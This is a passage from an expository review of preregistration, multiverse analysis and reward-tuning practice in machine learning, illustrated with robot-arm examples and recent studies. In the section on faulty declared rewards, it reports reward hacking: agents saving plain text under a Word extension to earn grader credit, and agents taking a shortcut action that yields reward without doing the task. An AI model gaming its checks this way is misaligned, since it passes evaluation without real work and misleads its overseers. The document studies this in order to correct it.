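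In Brodeur and colleagues' sample, trials in the five most prestigious journals were about 25 percentage points more likely to be preregistered, and those journals may also select papers differently. The researchers adjusted for some such differences but warn that the link between detailed plans and credible results might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. People who write plans by choice might take more care over them than people who are required to.

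Registered reports also change several things at once. Reviewers can improve the design before the study begins, and the promise of publication removes much of the reason to p-hack. Judging by the evidence, registered reports are promising, detailed plans probably help a little, and registration without a detailed plan seems to do little against p-hacking.

### Better theories and novel designs

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Maziarz reports that Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that a result's credibility depends much more on how well a theory explains the phenomenon than on whether researchers used statistical tests correctly, so psychologists should work on making better predictions. If a researcher registers the prediction that a penalty for jerky movement will help a robot arm but has no idea why it should, the researcher learns little about robot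 arms when the prediction comes true.

Defenders of preregistration can accept this and still want a registered plan. Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argue that tests of a theory need preregistration to be credible, while exploratory research doesn't. A dated plan shows whether the theory predicted the result or the researcher adapted the theory afterwards. Some claims also need hardly any theory. For example, a registered test of whether a robot arm holds a cube in 85% of attempts is useful to someone buying the arm.

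Maziarz's own objection is that researchers can choose a favorable design before they register, which he calls "pre-hacking". Journals reward findings that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small design decisions. A team can therefore register whichever defensible design is most likely to give a new result, then follow the plan exactly. For example, a drug company could compare an antihistamine with a sugar pill rather than with a placebo that also causes a dry mouth, which would make the drug look less effective. Each study would be honest, but the literature would still fill up with conflicting findings.

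A public registry helps somewhat, because readers can find all 20 trials of a drug, not just the one that worked. Maziarz replies that this isn't enough when the 20 designs differ, since their results will vary by more than chance. That seems right, although readers would at least discover that the effect depends on the design.

Pre-hacking is a serious problem for comparisons in reinforcement learning. Researchers who have spent months with a new algorithm know which environments suit it. They can register a comparison in one of those environments, with a reward tuned for their method, and the method's lead will hold up on new seeds.

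### Early attempts in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration mostly at workshops. Bell and Kampman wrote in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) that major conferences had already held several workshops for preregistered work only. They also suggested that researchers who can't predict their final hyperparameter values could instead register the range they will try or the method they will use to choose among them.

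The workshops don't seem to have changed much at first. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) saw no change in practice from the workshops at a computer vision conference in 2019 and at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The NeurIPS workshop's website still listed its papers as forthcoming.

Søgaard and colleagues wrote their paper on preregistration in natural language processing (NLP) as a dialogue between a supporter and a skeptic. The skeptic's best argument is that researchers in the field reuse the same datasets, so if they must register before the data exist, each dataset allows only one preregistered study. The supporter answers that more new test sets would be good, because the field may be overfitting to the old ones.

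The skeptic also thinks negative results are harder to establish in machine learning. One good result shows that a technique can work, but showing that it doesn't work means trying it in every reasonable setting. A researcher whose registered experiment fails has much more work to do before drawing a firm conclusion, and may prefer to keep adjusting the experiment until it succeeds. Announcing the idea publicly could make it even harder to give up. This is speculation about motives, though, and a registered plan would at least show readers that the first experiment failed.

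The paper ends by recommending preregistration only where a false positive could do serious harm, such as in medical or legal systems. In other areas, Søgaard and colleagues expect other researchers to catch mistakes quickly, because experiments are easy to repeat. They make a possible exception for training very large language models, which few others can afford to repeat. Much of reinforcement learning is now just as expensive.

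### A template for experiments on AI agents

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro of MIT argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones do. The paper concerns behavioral experiments, in which researchers give language models the kinds of tasks that psychologists give people. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to record:

- the exact model version, sampling settings, and limits on answer length and retries;
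- every prompt, word for word;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and what result would count as support;
- what happens to refused or unreadable answers;
- the model and prompt used for judging, if a language model scores the answers;
- which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory;
- how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis;
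- what data and code they will share.

They must also confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

The record of pilot runs is the most useful item for reward tuning. In Vaccaro's view, researchers who try fifteen prompts have done nothing wrong, but they should tell readers, since they may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer. Researchers who try fifteen reward functions should report that for the same reason.

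The template also allows plans that adapt to early results, if researchers write the rules down first. In Vaccaro's example, if a model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, the researchers give it 500 more tokens of context, and if it gets more than 90% right, they switch to harder questions. Reward tuning is harder to plan this way because designers often can't foresee what a trained arm will do wrong. But they could tune freely and register only the confirmatory run.

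To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. On the experiment's scale, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.

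A researcher could pick three models from this set and report that all of them show human-like anchoring, or pick others and report that none do. Vaccaro describes the experiment as an illustration, and the range isn't a measure of error, because some models may really be more prone to anchoring than others and some scores may be extreme by chance. But the experiment shows that when a paper reports only one defensible specification, readers may learn very little about the others.

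Vaccaro also answers six objections:

| Objection | Vaccaro's reply |
|---|---|
| An experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds doesn't need preregistration | Low cost removes the natural limit on how many versions a researcher tries |
| Researchers can explore first and register only what worked | They have to disclose their pilot runs, and lying becomes riskier |
| It favors significance tests | Researchers can register estimates or predictions instead |
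| It discourages unexpected discoveries | They can still report them, labeled as exploratory |
| Any single specification is arbitrary | They can register a whole set and report every result |
| Publishing the code is enough | Code reproduces the final version but doesn't reveal the discarded ones |

The reply about exploring first is the weakest, because nobody can check a record of pilot runs that the researcher did alone on a laptop. The promise that data collection hasn't begun has the same problem.

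### Waiting for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to make that promise easier to check. Researchers develop their procedure on existing language models, then register it in full, along with which future models will qualify. They run the confirmatory analysis on the first qualifying model that a company releases afterwards. In their data, the median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

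They tested the idea on two tasks where the right answer was known. In one, language models labeled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any "AI" label was presumably wrong. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the models should have picked the second day about half the time.

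Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on models from four companies. Some configurations nudged the model toward a false finding, for example by describing a diet program as promising. Others changed only the sampling settings or presented ten items at once. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day in at least 53% of diaries. They then checked whether the configuration met the same threshold on the next model released.

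About 73% of the manipulated configurations failed on the next model (17 of 23 in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diet task). Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and 6 of the 7 configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

Many of these configurations would have failed through noise alone. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. If the diet scores were that random, about 31% of configurations would look manipulated on any given model, and about 69% of those would fail on the next one. Thomas and colleagues' published scores allow a more direct check, because they show how often any configuration crossed the threshold.

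| | Review task | Diet task |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that crossed the threshold | 23 of 197 | 44 of 184 |
| Expected failures if one model's score says nothing about the next | 88% | 76% |
| Actual failures | 74% | 73% |

In the diet task, configurations failed about as often as they would have if success on one model were unrelated to success on the next. In the review task, they carried over about twice as often as they would have by chance, so some of the manipulation probably worked on more than one model.

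The preregistered result of 6 out of 7 is also weaker than it sounds. With coin-flip noise in the diet task, about five of the seven configurations should have failed anyway. The six diet configurations used plain wording with no nudge toward the second day, and differed only in sampling settings and how many diaries the model read at once. All six used the same 100 diaries, so they were closer to one lucky result than to six separate manipulations.

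This is partly due to the threshold, which Thomas and colleagues set at 53% to catch small shifts. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only 2 of the 44 diet scores reached 59%, and both fell below it on the next model.

A test that exposes luck is still useful, since p-hacking works largely by selecting lucky results. But these figures can't show that a new model gives better protection than 100 new diaries would. Thomas and colleagues also found that committing to a configuration in advance matters as much as waiting for a new model. Four of the six models released after their registration still had at least one configuration that crossed a threshold, so a researcher who waited for a newer model and searched again could often have found one.

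The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a real effect, making the second day lower more often, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

### What doesn't exist yet in reinforcement learning

Preregistration works only if researchers can't see the result before they commit to the plan. A psychologist who hasn't recruited anyone has no data to look at, but a researcher with a simulated robot arm can train it tonight and register the experiment tomorrow as if it hadn't been run. Suppose the researcher secretly trains five batches of five arms and registers the random seeds from the best batch. If individual arms vary by 10 points, as in the earlier examples, the published score will be about 5 points too high, and anyone who reruns those seeds may well get the same inflated score.

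The researcher could prevent this by publishing the plan and then taking the seeds from the next public lottery draw, so that nobody can know them in advance. Private practice runs would do no harm, because they would use other seeds. This takes almost no extra work, but it protects only against lucky training runs.

Other claims need other kinds of unseen data. If researchers claim that a reward works for cubes of many weights, someone else could choose the test weights after the researchers register their plan. Researchers can test mathematical reasoning on the next year's competition problems, as they did with AIME 2025 for models whose developers had already seen AIME 2024. For chatbots, people can vote on answers after the model's release.

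The next model released could also serve this purpose in RLHF and RLVR, but it would often be too strict a test. Thomas and colleagues use a language model to read food diaries, and a real finding about the diaries should still appear when a different model reads them. In reinforcement learning, researchers are trying to improve the model itself. A reward that fails on the next model may still have improved the one it was designed for, so the failure is evidence against a claim that the reward works in general, but not against a claim about the first model.

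## What running every reasonable specification shows

A preregistered plan commits researchers to one set of choices, but it doesn't show what the other choices would have produced. If a team registers a discount factor of 0.99 and reports the result faithfully, readers still don't know whether 0.95 would have reversed it. A multiverse analysis runs all reasonable combinations of choices and reports every result.

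### One survey, 120 data sets

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalyzed two surveys by Kristina Durante and colleagues, who had reported that single women were less religious at peak fertility, while women in relationships were more religious. The p-value was 0.012 in the first survey, which included 275 women.

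Steegen and colleagues listed five decisions behind that number and took the alternatives from Durante's other papers where they could:

- which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile (five options);
- how to estimate when the next period starts (two options);
- whether women who are dating one partner count as single, count as in a relationship or drop out of the analysis (three options);
- whether to exclude women with unusual cycle lengths (three options);
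- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options).

This gives 180 combinations. Of the 120 that are consistent, only 7 produced a significant result. The second survey, of 502 women, allowed 210 combinations, and 88 of them (42%) were significant. Much of the disagreement there came from the definitions of fertility and relationship status. When women who were dating one partner counted as being in a relationship, most of the results were not significant.

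The analysis shows where researchers need a better reason for their choice of definition, though it can't show which definition is right. A clearer survey question about relationships would have cut the 120 combinations to 40. Steegen and colleagues call this "deflating" the multiverse.

### Testing all the results together

Seven significant results out of 120 is about what chance would produce. The 42% in the second survey is harder to judge, because all 210 analyses use answers from the same women. If one analysis is significant by luck, similar analyses probably will be too.

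Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), the team behind the "When I'm Sixty-Four" experiment, proposed a test for this situation in *Specification Curve*. One of their examples was a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The method works as follows:

1. List the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate each other. For the hurricanes, there were 1,728.
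2. Run them all and plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one. This plot is the specification curve.
3. Shuffle the names among the hurricanes, so that any link between names and deaths is due to chance, and run all 1,728 specifications again. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the real curve with the shuffled ones, for example by the median estimate or the number of significant results.

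The p-value for the whole set is the share of shuffles that produce a curve at least as extreme as the real one. Shuffling preserves the overlap between specifications, so the joint test keeps its 5% error rate.

Estimates for the hurricanes ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and most were positive. But only 37 specifications significantly supported the original claim, fewer than the 43 or so that two-sided tests at the 5% level would produce on average if names had no effect. A researcher could honestly have published any of the 37, and readers could not have known about the rest.

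### 457 analysts and 100 claims

A multiverse analysis covers only the choices that one team considers reasonable. Another approach is to give the same data to many analysts and let each decide how to analyse it. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in Nature. They picked one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the data for each to at least five analysts. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

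| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 Cohen's d of the original | 34% |
| Estimates within 0.20 Cohen's d of the original | 57% |
| Reanalyses that reached the same conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that held for every reanalyst | 34% |
| Mean effect in the original studies | 0.73 |
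| Mean effect in the reanalyses | 0.49 |

Cohen's d measures a difference between groups in standard deviations. If every reanalysis had had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, only about 22% of claims would have held for all five analysts. The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims hold up under reanalysis better than others. Nearly half of the claims from experiments held for every analyst, compared with less than a third of those from observational data, which usually leave analysts more choices. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert did not agree with the originals more often.

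The spread among analysts doesn't prove that the original researchers were biased. Even if each original researcher had picked one defensible analysis at random, reanalysts would still disagree with them and with each other, because a loosely worded claim allows many analyses. Some reanalysts may also have made mistakes.

The drop in the mean effect is better evidence of bias, because random choices would produce overestimates and underestimates equally often. Sampling luck can't explain the drop, since both groups used the same data. But Aczel and colleagues point out that the original researchers may not have favored large effects; the reanalysts may have favored small ones. Selection could also contribute, because the original claims all rested on significant results. Even if researchers had chosen their analyses at random, the study would have included mainly the researchers whose choices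 happened to give large effects. The median effect fell less than the mean, from 0.43 to 0.35.

Aczel and colleagues expect that preregistration would reduce or remove the drop but do little about the spread.

### Multiverses run by AI agents

Few teams can recruit hundreds of analysts. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the work.

First, 150 agents tested the same six hypotheses on one set of stock-market data. They disagreed because they made different defensible choices, as people do. For example, agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. But the agents considered fewer options than people. None of them used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study, though the wording of the instructions may have contributed. Reading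 reviews of their work barely reduced the agents' disagreement. After seeing the five top-rated reports, many agents switched to their methods, mostly by imitation, so the later agreement is weak evidence that those methods were right.

Gao and Xiao therefore divided the work differently for their main study of ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, a second removed invalid ones before any results existed, a third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the code. This produced 1,755 estimates at a median cost of $56 per paper. The share of specifications that kept both the published direction and statistical significance ranged from 0% to 78% across papers. Direction was usually much more stable than significance.

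The share of specifications that support a result can mislead in both directions. For one paper, all 216 estimates were positive but only 30% were significant, yet a joint test of all the specifications together gave p = 0.035. For another, 47% of specifications supported the published result, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment had happened, so they were probably picking up something other than the treatment.

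When a model from another company repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. In one case, it found 46% support where the first model had found 10%, because none of its specifications included a control that the first model had used in all of its own. Deciding which specifications are reasonable is therefore another choice that can change the result.

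### Optimizers and batch sizes

These studies reused existing data, but in machine learning each combination usually requires training a new system. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, trained systems for only some combinations and predicted the scores of the rest. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings are likely to have similar scores and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A program then chose the next settings to test so that total uncertainty would fall as much as possible.

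They applied this to a dispute about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. An earlier study had found that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum beat Adam, a popular alternative. In two replications, the advantage disappeared when researchers also tuned epsilon, a small constant in Adam that people usually ignore.

Bell and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on an image classification task at 96 combinations of epsilon and learning rate. Epsilon made almost no difference, while the learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the performance gap between the two optimizers. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better below about 0.001. They concluded that the choice of optimizer may matter little if the learning rate is suitable.

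However, each comparison gave both optimizers the same learning rate. The same rate leads to different step sizes in the two algorithms, so one that suits the first can handicap the second. A researcher who wanted the best classifier would tune the rate separately for each optimizer.

Their second case was batch size, the number of training examples a network processes before each update. Several studies had found that networks trained with large batches did worse on new images. Bell and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate, network and dataset, and found that on two datasets, larger batches didn't reduce accuracy as long as the learning rate rose too.

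The evidence for this interaction is fairly weak. The data were only about 1.7 times as likely under a model with the interaction as under one without it. Bell and colleagues also discarded 124 of their 224 runs because they had failed or had not fitted their training data closely enough, and no network learned anything useful on the third dataset.

### The cost of 540 training runs

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two algorithms for training the robot arm. The researcher considers six rewards, three discount factors and three learning rates reasonable, which makes 54 settings, and uses five seeds:

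6 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 540 runs

At two hours each, the runs would take 45 days on one machine. Booth and colleagues could test 5,196 rewards because their task was tiny, and Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications required no training.

Training separately for each setting takes more computation, but it makes the luck in one setting largely independent of the luck in another, which a multiverse analysis of a survey can't do. If runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between the algorithms in a single setting has a standard error of 6.3 points. The average gap over all 54 settings has a standard error of 0.9 points. The researcher can also use Simonsohn and colleagues' joint test by shuffling the algorithm labels among the ten runs in each setting.

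Cheaper plans give up some of this information:

| Plan | Runs | Standard error of the average gap | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 settings, five seeds | 540 | 0.9 points | Choices outside the grid |
| All 54 settings, one seed | 108 | 1.9 points | Whether an odd result in one setting is luck |
| 12 random settings, five seeds | 120 | At least 1.8 points | Rare exceptions |
| 60 runs and a simple model | 60 | 2.6 points | Rewards that suit only one algorithm |

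If the ranking of the algorithms reverses in 4 of the 54 settings, a random sample of 12 settings has a 35% chance of missing all four. The sample's average gap also depends on which settings the researcher draws.

The simple model in the last row adds separate effects for the reward, the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm. It has only 11 numbers to estimate, so 60 runs are enough. But it assumes that a reward helps both algorithms equally, which critics of reward tuning doubt. Allowing every pair of choices to interact raises the count to 44 and requires more runs. A Gaussian process can learn some interactions from the data, but it works best when scores change smoothly, and here the six rewards have no natural order and training often fails abruptly.

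Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend a small multiverse limited to the most important choices. The researcher could vary only the reward and the algorithm, which takes 60 runs but gives no information about other discount factors or learning rates. Linde and colleagues suggest preregistering which choices to vary, because someone who picks the "important" ones after seeing results regains the flexibility that the multiverse was meant to remove. They also want researchers to report combinations that failed to run, which papers often leave out.

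### Giving bad specifications equal weight

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that it gives bad specifications as much weight as good ones. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) provoked a dispute about this with *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*. To study what makes welfare states generous, they combined 262,143 sets of control variables with 1,512 combinations of other choices, such as countries, years and outcome measures. The resulting 396 million regressions produced about 3.6 billion estimates. Most of the 18 factors they studied were significant in only 20% to 40% of estimates, and almost all had many positive and many negative estimates. The choice of sample and outcome measure mattered more than the choice of controls.

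The sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that many of these regressions had no justification and that including them can hide robust findings (LMU Munich, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg*, 2025). When she removed most of the unjustified specifications, the estimates became more stable, according to *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026), a paper on how to display multiverse results.

In *Reply to Auspurg* (2025), Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that experts disagree about which regressions are justified, and that more than 65% of the estimates for one factor, union membership, were still not significant in Auspurg's smaller set. This is a fair reason to doubt that the link is robust, but it doesn't show that the estimates conflict. If a real effect is so small that each regression has a 35% chance of detecting it, about 65% of the estimates will not be significant even if every specification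 is sound.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas had also restricted their original analysis, for example to the 10% of regressions that fitted the data best, and the results hardly changed. But a regression can fit the data well without estimating the effect of interest. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) instead restricted three well-known multiverses to specifications consistent with a stated causal theory. One result still looked fragile. In another case, the instability came from specifications that the theory ruled out, and in the third, a result that had been judged fragile now looked robust.

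Auspurg's objection seems right for any conclusion that rests on counting results, because the count depends on how finely the researcher divides the options. If one of the six robot-arm rewards is bad and the researcher adds five slight variations of it, the share of bad rewards rises from 17% to 55%, even though the algorithms have not changed. The most common result in a multiverse is also not the one most likely to be true, although a plot can easily give that impression.

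Ganslmeier and Vlandas have a stronger case when they use the multiverse to find which choices matter. Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues propose a more systematic way to do this in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*. Their method divides the variation in results among individual choices and combinations of choices. For the robot arm, it could show that most of the variation comes from two rewards that work with only one algorithm. That would be more useful than knowing that the new algorithm won in 60% of settings.

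### The average reward or the best one

When analysts reach conflicting conclusions from one survey, at least some of them must be wrong about the women surveyed. But two rewards can train robot arms that succeed 50% and 90% of the time, and both figures can be correct. A designer would use the second reward, so the average of the two success rates wouldn't describe an arm that anyone would build.

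Comparing methods by their average score rather than their best can change which one wins. In the earlier invented comparison, the new method's success rates with three rewards were 70%, 78% and 85%, and the baseline's were 82%, 79% and 74%. The table shows the expected score when a designer tries some of these rewards at random and keeps the best.

| Rewards tried | New method | Baseline | Leader |
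|---|---|---|---|
| One | 77.7% | 78.3% | Baseline by 0.7 points |
| Two | 82.7% | 81.0% | New method by 1.7 points |
| Three | 85.0% | 82.0% | New method by 3 points |

The average over rewards is the expected score for a designer who tries only one, such as someone who takes a reward from another paper and can't tune it. A designer who can try all three should compare each method's best result.

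Averaging makes more sense for conditions the designer can't control, such as the cube's weight or the friction of the table. It would therefore be reasonable to choose the best reward, discount factor and learning rate for each algorithm, then average its performance over the conditions the arm will face. Bell and colleagues similarly recommend broad exploration during research and optimization closer to deployment.

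The full grid is still useful to a designer who wants only the best arm. A reward that works at all three learning rates is a safer choice than one that scores slightly higher at a single rate, especially if the algorithm may change later. But picking the winner from the grid brings back selection bias, so the designer still needs to retrain it on fresh seeds.

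## Whether to declare specification choices before training

Most reinforcement learning projects can't run every reasonable combination of choices, so researchers have to decide which choices to fix before training, which to leave open, and what to tell readers about the rest.

### Four policies

The strictest policy is to declare the reward function before training and report whatever it produces. This prevents researchers from picking a reward that scored well by luck, and it lets people whom the system will affect object to the reward before it is used. But the result measures the designer's first guess. In the earlier example with 20 rewards of differing quality, a reward declared in advance would average 60% success, while the one chosen by tuning would average 77% even on fresh seeds.

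A looser declaration fixes the task metric, the reward search method and the number of attempts, but leaves the reward free. This restricts the choices most likely to mislead readers while still letting designers improve the robot. Readers also learn how long the search was, which they need to know to estimate selection bias. Bell and Kampman had a similar idea for hyperparameters.

Researchers could also tune freely and then publish everything they tried. This suits projects where designers learn what to fix only by watching robots fail. However, it depends on complete records, and a researcher who lists every reward can still mislead readers by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

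Finally, researchers could declare nothing and rely on held-out tests. Such tests measure the result directly, so readers don't have to trust anyone's account of the search. For example, the reward-search method ERA-U kept its lead on tasks that had played no part in its 24 rounds of development. However, a team can run several held-out tests and report only the most flattering one.

How well each policy works depends on which of the four kinds of claim a paper makes.

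| Policy | Capability | Comparative | Causal | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the reward | Tests only a first guess | Unfair if the reward suits one method | Unfair if the reward suits one version | No evidence |
| Declare metric, search and budget | More than necessary | Strong if the rival gets an equal search | Strong if the system without the component gets its own search | Useful if it names other settings |
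| Disclose the search afterwards | Helpful | Exposes unequal tuning but can't repair it | Exposes unequal tuning but can't repair it | Shows which settings the team tried |
| Held-out tests only | Enough | Can't correct unequal tuning | Can't correct unequal tuning | Best evidence |

Declaring a reward in advance can make a comparison look more trustworthy than it is. In the invented example of the robot arm with memory, researchers who declared the reward in advance would still have credited the memory with 25 points instead of 6. For comparative and causal claims, the most useful commitment is therefore to give each method an equal tuning budget.

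### A reward search registered in advance

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) declared how the reward would be searched for but did not fix the reward itself in advance. The agents lived in small grid worlds where they had to find keys, open doors and pick up objects. Each candidate reward was a list of twelve numbers that set how much reward the agent received for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, or opening or closing a door.

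Before the search began, Metoyer published the code, the search settings, the rule for choosing a winner, and every later test with its seeds. The rest of the study followed this plan:

1. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 rewards, with three seeds on each of two tasks.
2. The three best rewards from each search got ten fresh seeds per task, and the best of the three became that search's winner.
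3. Both winners faced a task that neither search had used, with 20 fresh seeds.

The second step changed the ranking. The evolutionary search's three finalists scored 0.68 to 0.71 during the search but only 0.50 to 0.60 on fresh seeds. The random search's three finalists scored 0.51 to 0.61 during the search and about 0.63 on fresh seeds, which put all three ahead of the evolutionary search's finalists. Selection bias could explain why the evolutionary search's scores fell, but not why the random search's scores rose. Metoyer suggests that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty.

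On the held-out task, the evolutionary winner averaged 0.46 over training, compared with 0.30 for the random winner and less than 0.01 for agents that received only the task's own reward. Metoyer had also predicted that the evolutionary winner would beat the random one on both training tasks. Those two predictions failed, and the paper reports this. It also reports that an older, handmade reward with extra information about the held-out task solved it with all 20 seeds, while the evolutionary winner solved it with 4.

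All this cost about $29 in computing, so expense is a poor reason to skip a declaration on small problems. This argument doesn't extend to larger robots and language models.

### When the declared reward is faulty

Metoyer then gave new agents an action that let them collect reward without doing the task. Average success with the evolutionary winner fell from 0.83 to 0.14. The action hadn't existed during the search, so neither the registered search nor the held-out task could have exposed the weakness.

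The best argument against binding declarations is that designers often discover such faults only when a policy exploits them. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes language-model agents that had to produce office files. An agent could save plain text with a Word extension and still earn partial credit, because the simulated user who graded it looked only at the text. Agents exploited this more and more during training. The researchers then gave zero reward for missing or invalid files. A binding declaration that forbade this change would have kept a known fault in place for no benefit.

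Dated amendments solve most of this problem. The team keeps the old reward on record, adds the new version, describes what prompted the change, and counts the earlier runs as part of the search. Every method in the comparison gets the corrected reward and the same number of extra attempts. Because the confirmatory runs use fresh seeds, changes made before they start can't bias their average score.

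Software can keep much of this record. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system that stores each version of a reward with the reason for choosing it, the criteria that changed and a link to the previous version. Each version also has a hash, a short code computed from its file. If anyone edits the file, the hash changes. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of reusing training data, keeps its three amendments as separate dated files, so readers can still see the original plan.

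Researchers may amend their plans many times. *Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of robot memory, has 16 amendments in its main chain, one of which added new experiments after earlier results were known. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) discloses that its researchers replaced the question set three days after freezing it and changed the main analysis scripts five times. A long list doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Metoyer's list has 18 entries, mostly about crashes, budgets and other practical matters. Readers need to know which changes affected the science and what the researchers had already seen when they made them. Metoyer's list marks whether each change was scientific, although that is the researcher's own judgment.

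### One large run, secret rewards and private pilots

A team that can afford only one training run can still declare its metric, judge and test prompts. This takes almost no effort, and the team can do it even after training starts, provided nobody has looked at the results. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of findings from chest X-rays. After developing their training method by trial and error, they launched three fresh runs and recorded the evaluation plan before reading any of the new checklists.

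The plan required better detection of wrong report sentences without too many false alarms, as judged by two checkers that had not supplied the reward. Detection improved by about 12 points on new patients according to both checkers, but false alarms stayed within the limit according to only one. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore reported that the method had missed its joint target. A team with only one run could commit to a plan in the same way, but it still could not measure how much results vary between runs.

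Companies also object that their rewards are trade secrets. They could declare the metric and tuning budget without revealing the reward, or they could publish a hash of the full declaration and show the document to an auditor later. The hash would expose any later edits, but it wouldn't prove when the document was written. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the hash of its plan, but only the researchers' private records show the date. An outside timestamp would fix that. A company could still hash ten different declarations and show the auditor only the most convenient one, so it should have to number them and account for them all.

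A timestamp also cannot rule out earlier experiments. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), Metoyer's previous study, even the dates of the plans were self-reported. The later study made the date public but listed the final seeds in advance, which still allows the private seed hunting described earlier. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a study of models that predict the effects of actions, drew its seeds by public lottery. After registering their plan, the researchers computed the seeds from the plan's hash and a random number that a public service published later.

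A team can still use private pilot runs to find out which environment favors its method, so the declaration should also include the number of pilot runs, as Vaccaro's template does. A team that wanted to hide some runs would then have to lie about the number instead of just leaving them out.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) is an example of honest disclosure. Sakib trained a language model to use office tools that sometimes fail, and tested whether training improves when all attempts at a task face the same failures. Two independent services timestamped the study's plan, but one of the 14 runs had already finished. Sakib disclosed this, and also disclosed that the run's results were known when one of the secondary thresholds was set.

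With shared failures, the trained model's final success rate was higher with all three seeds, by an average of 5.1 points. Many papers would have led with that result. But Sakib had registered average success over the course of training as the main measure and required every seed to improve. One seed fell short by 0.2 points, so Sakib reported a miss. Requiring all three seeds to improve is a crude rule, and the miss doesn't show that the method fails, but it shows how declaring a measure in advance prevents a researcher from switching to whichever one came out best.

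Such declarations would be more common if conferences asked for them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends asking researchers on submission forms whether they preregistered their study and, if not, why not. It also suggests that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried, and that funding agencies could make registration a condition of their grants. These recommendations concern behavioral experiments on AI agents, but the question about configurations would be just as useful for reward tuning.

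### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard document for recording what a system optimizes and how that changes. It has six sections:

- basic details about the system and who runs it;
- the goal, the metrics and known cases of reward hacking;
- the people and institutions that the system affects;
- the implementation, including how designers built the reward and scaled its terms;
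- the evaluation;
- maintenance, with a changelog and a list of events that should prompt a review.

Several of the template's questions are directly relevant to reward tuning. Designers have to name any metric they used to tune the system but left out of the reward, and say whether they tried other algorithms. But they don't have to report how many rewards they discarded or how much tuning a rival method received.

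The larger difference between Reward Reports and preregistration is their purpose. Preregistration depends on separating the specification of a system beforehand from its evaluation afterwards. Gilbert and colleagues want a "living document" that removes this separation, because a deployed system changes its surroundings in ways nobody can fully predict. A music recommender, for instance, may change what people listen to and then learn from the change. A team could use both, with a fixed declaration for the experiment and a Reward Report for the product.

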